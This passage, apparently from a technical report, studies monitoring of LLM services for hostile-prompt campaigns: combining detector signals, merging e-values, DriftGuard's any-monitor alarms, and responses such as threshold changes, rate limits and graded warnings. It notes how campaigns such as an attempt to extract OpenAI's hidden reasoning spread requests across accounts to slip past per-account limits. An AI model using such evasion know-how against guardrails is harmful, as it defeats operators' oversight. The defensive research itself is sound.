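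Neither combiner worked well on new types of attack. When the first was trained on four types and tested on a fifth, its average AUC was 0.63, and on two types it did worse than chance. The results on human-written attacks look better, but the hostile and harmless conversations in that test came from different collections, so a detector could score higher by recognising which collection a conversation came from.

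Thresholds transferred even worse than rankings. With a threshold set on the artificial data, the first combiner caught only 21% of the human-written attacks and flagged 2% of harmless conversations. In another test, with thresholds set the same way, the two combiners flagged 80% and 100% of ordinary conversations. An operator therefore has to set the threshold on their own traffic.

Full-transcript classifiers did better than the combiner on the benchmark, and the combiner may be only slightly faster. Computing its three signals took 73 milliseconds per turn, while Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to process a full transcript of eight user turns. A combiner trained to weight a classifier's output together with account data and the drift alarm might be more useful, but the study did not test one.

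### Merging e-values

An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis, such as "the stream has not changed", without requiring a model of the change. It is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2019) prove in *E-values* that the average of several e-values is also an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another. If another rule with the same guarantee treats all the e-values alike and gives a result above 1, the average is at least as high.

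Multiplying e-values is riskier because the product may not be an e-value if the detectors are dependent. Suppose that in an unchanged stream, each of two detectors has an e-value of 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise 0, which averages 1. If they read the same embedding and always agree, their product is 400 with probability 1/20. That averages 20, so the product is not an e-value. If they are independent, the product is 400 with probability only 1/400, so it averages 1 and is still an e-value.

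Products are also valid if each new e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier ones. Tests on successive days' prompts could meet this condition. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), products vary widely, and a single e-value of zero makes the whole product zero. By contrast, independent p-values are easy to merge and dependent ones are hard, according to *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020).

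The averaging rule also works for running detectors, because Shin and colleagues show that an average of e-detectors with weights fixed in advance is itself an e-detector and keeps the ARL guarantee. An operator could average one detector on embeddings, one on near-duplicates and one on refusals. If only one of ten equally weighted detectors responds, its value must reach ten times the usual threshold to raise an alarm. For an ARL of 10 million, this lengthens the detection delay by about 14%. If all ten reach 1,000, the average is still only 1,000, even if the detectors are independent.

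The detectors must also be valid on the same information. A conformal test martingale's guarantee, for example, holds only if the decision to stop depends solely on the ranks it bets on. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas (2024) ran one on sequences of zeros and ones with no drift and stopped at the first run of five zeros. The average wealth was 1.39, above the permitted 1. An operator could make the same mistake by checking the martingale's wealth whenever the raw prompts look suspicious.

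Their remedy is to shrink the evidence before averaging. A function called an adjuster takes the highest wealth M so far and replaces it with a smaller value. One suitable adjuster is

(M − 1 − ln M) / (ln M)²

One adjuster turns a maximum of 1,000 into about 21. Choe and Ramdas prove their result for a single running test, so it doesn't directly cover detectors that start a new test at every prompt.

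An operator can average the e-values from the stream detectors to decide whether to raise a drift alarm, then use the alarm to adjust the assumed base rate of hostile prompts when judging each prompt. The stream e-values can't show that a particular prompt is hostile. A guardrail could produce an e-value against "this prompt is harmless", but averaging it with e-values against "the stream has not changed" would mix evidence about two different hypotheses.

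### Alarms from any of several monitors

A simpler rule raises an alarm when any monitor passes its own threshold. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a classifier of toxic online comments. Five groups of monitors compare a new batch of comments with a reference batch. One test used later comments from the Civil Comments dataset, and the other applied a classifier trained on Jigsaw comments to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech written to fool classifiers. The table shows one measure from each group, with values that passed their thresholds in bold.

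| Monitor | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall text distribution | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Rise in attacks on identity groups | 0.005 | **0.033** | no data |
| Rise in classifier uncertainty | 0.03 | 0.007 | **0.219** |
| Rise in average predicted toxicity | 0.03 | −0.001 | **0.141** |
| Rise in missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | 0.005 | **0.012** | **0.131** |

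The global monitor missed both shifts. On Civil Comments, attacks on identity groups became more common while the text as a whole changed little. The DynaHate result depends on the threshold, since 0.25 would have triggered an alarm. Xin and colleagues did not report how often the monitors raise alarms on unchanged data, and false alarms accumulate when any one monitor can trigger an alarm. The global monitor used short character sequences instead of embeddings, and two of the others relied on human labels, which live traffic lacks. Xin and colleagues suggest delayed reviews or disagreement between models as substitutes.

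After an alarm, the system retrains the classifier on 800 labelled comments, chosen mainly from its likely errors. On DynaHate, recall rose from 0.7107 to 0.8523. Retraining on 800 random comments, balanced between toxic and harmless, raised it to 0.8171, so about three quarters of the gain came from using recent data rather than from selecting likely errors. This comparison is uncertain because the tests may have used different comments. The reported figures imply that 43% of the test comments were toxic for the random version but 55% for the other two results.

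The reported accuracy implies that as recall rose, the share of harmless comments flagged also rose, from about 63% to 71%. Macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight, hardly changed (0.5328 to 0.5343). Part of the gain in recall may come from the threshold alone, because Xin and colleagues reset it on DynaHate data for the retrained models, aiming for a recall of 0.85, but left the original model with its threshold from Jigsaw.

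### Responding to an alarm

The first response to a drift alarm should be to read some prompts, because this takes little effort and does not affect users. Sampling at random from the whole stream is inefficient, since even if hostile prompts have risen to 1%, a sample of 300 would contain only about three. Sampling from the affected cluster is better, and the sample should include prompts that the classifier did not flag, since a new technique may evade it. To investigate possible distillation, the analyst has to compare groups of prompts and accounts.

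If the sample suggests a campaign, the operator can tighten the classifier's threshold for the affected cluster. If this raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%, a cluster with 10,000 ordinary prompts a day would produce 400 more false positives daily. The same change across a stream of a million prompts a day would add about 40,000. The drift detector should keep scoring prompts that the guardrail blocks. Otherwise, successful blocking would look like the end of the campaign, and the operator might relax the threshold too soon.

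Rate limits slow a campaign without requiring certainty about any one account. They work best when a few accounts send most of the prompts. The attempt to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning averaged four requests per account, so a per-account limit would hardly affect it. Limiting the whole cluster would slow the campaign, but it would also slow ordinary users.

Retraining takes longer because it needs labelled examples. It also changes the classifier's scores, so any CUSUM that uses them must be recalibrated. Re-baselining should come last, so that the new reference set doesn't include the campaign.

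None of these steps requires blocking a user because of the alarm alone. With a base rate of 1%, 99% of all prompts are still harmless, as are about half of those in the affected cluster. Blocking everyone who sent a prompt in that cluster could shut out thousands of ordinary users a day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a similar point about computer networks, where a user flagged by a good detector may still be more likely to be legitimate than a hacker. Acting on every signal is costly, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so the paper analyses policies that specify a waiting time.

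Blocking therefore needs evidence about the account itself, such as shared payment details or repeated flags. Repeated flags may not be independent, though, since a chemistry student can trigger the same false positive ten times. The classifier's error rate within the cluster also matters. If half the cluster is hostile and the classifier flags 20% of harmless chemistry questions instead of 1%, its flags are correct 82% of the time instead of 99%. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend checking false-positive rates across languages and subjects for this reason.

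*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* suggests responding in graded steps when the evidence about a user is incomplete. The system first warns the user and asks what they intend. It can then require confirmation or stronger authentication, and after that move the conversation to a more cautious model. It ends the session only if the risk persists, and keeps a record for review.
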